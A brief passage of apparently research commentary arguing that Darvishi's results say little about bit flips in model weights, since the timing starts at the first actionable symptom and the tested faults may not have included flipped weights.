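These results provide little evidence about bit flips in weights. Darvishi measures time from the first symptom that calls for action, which leaves out the time a corrupted model runs without such a symptom. The hardware faults in the tests also may not have included flipped weights.
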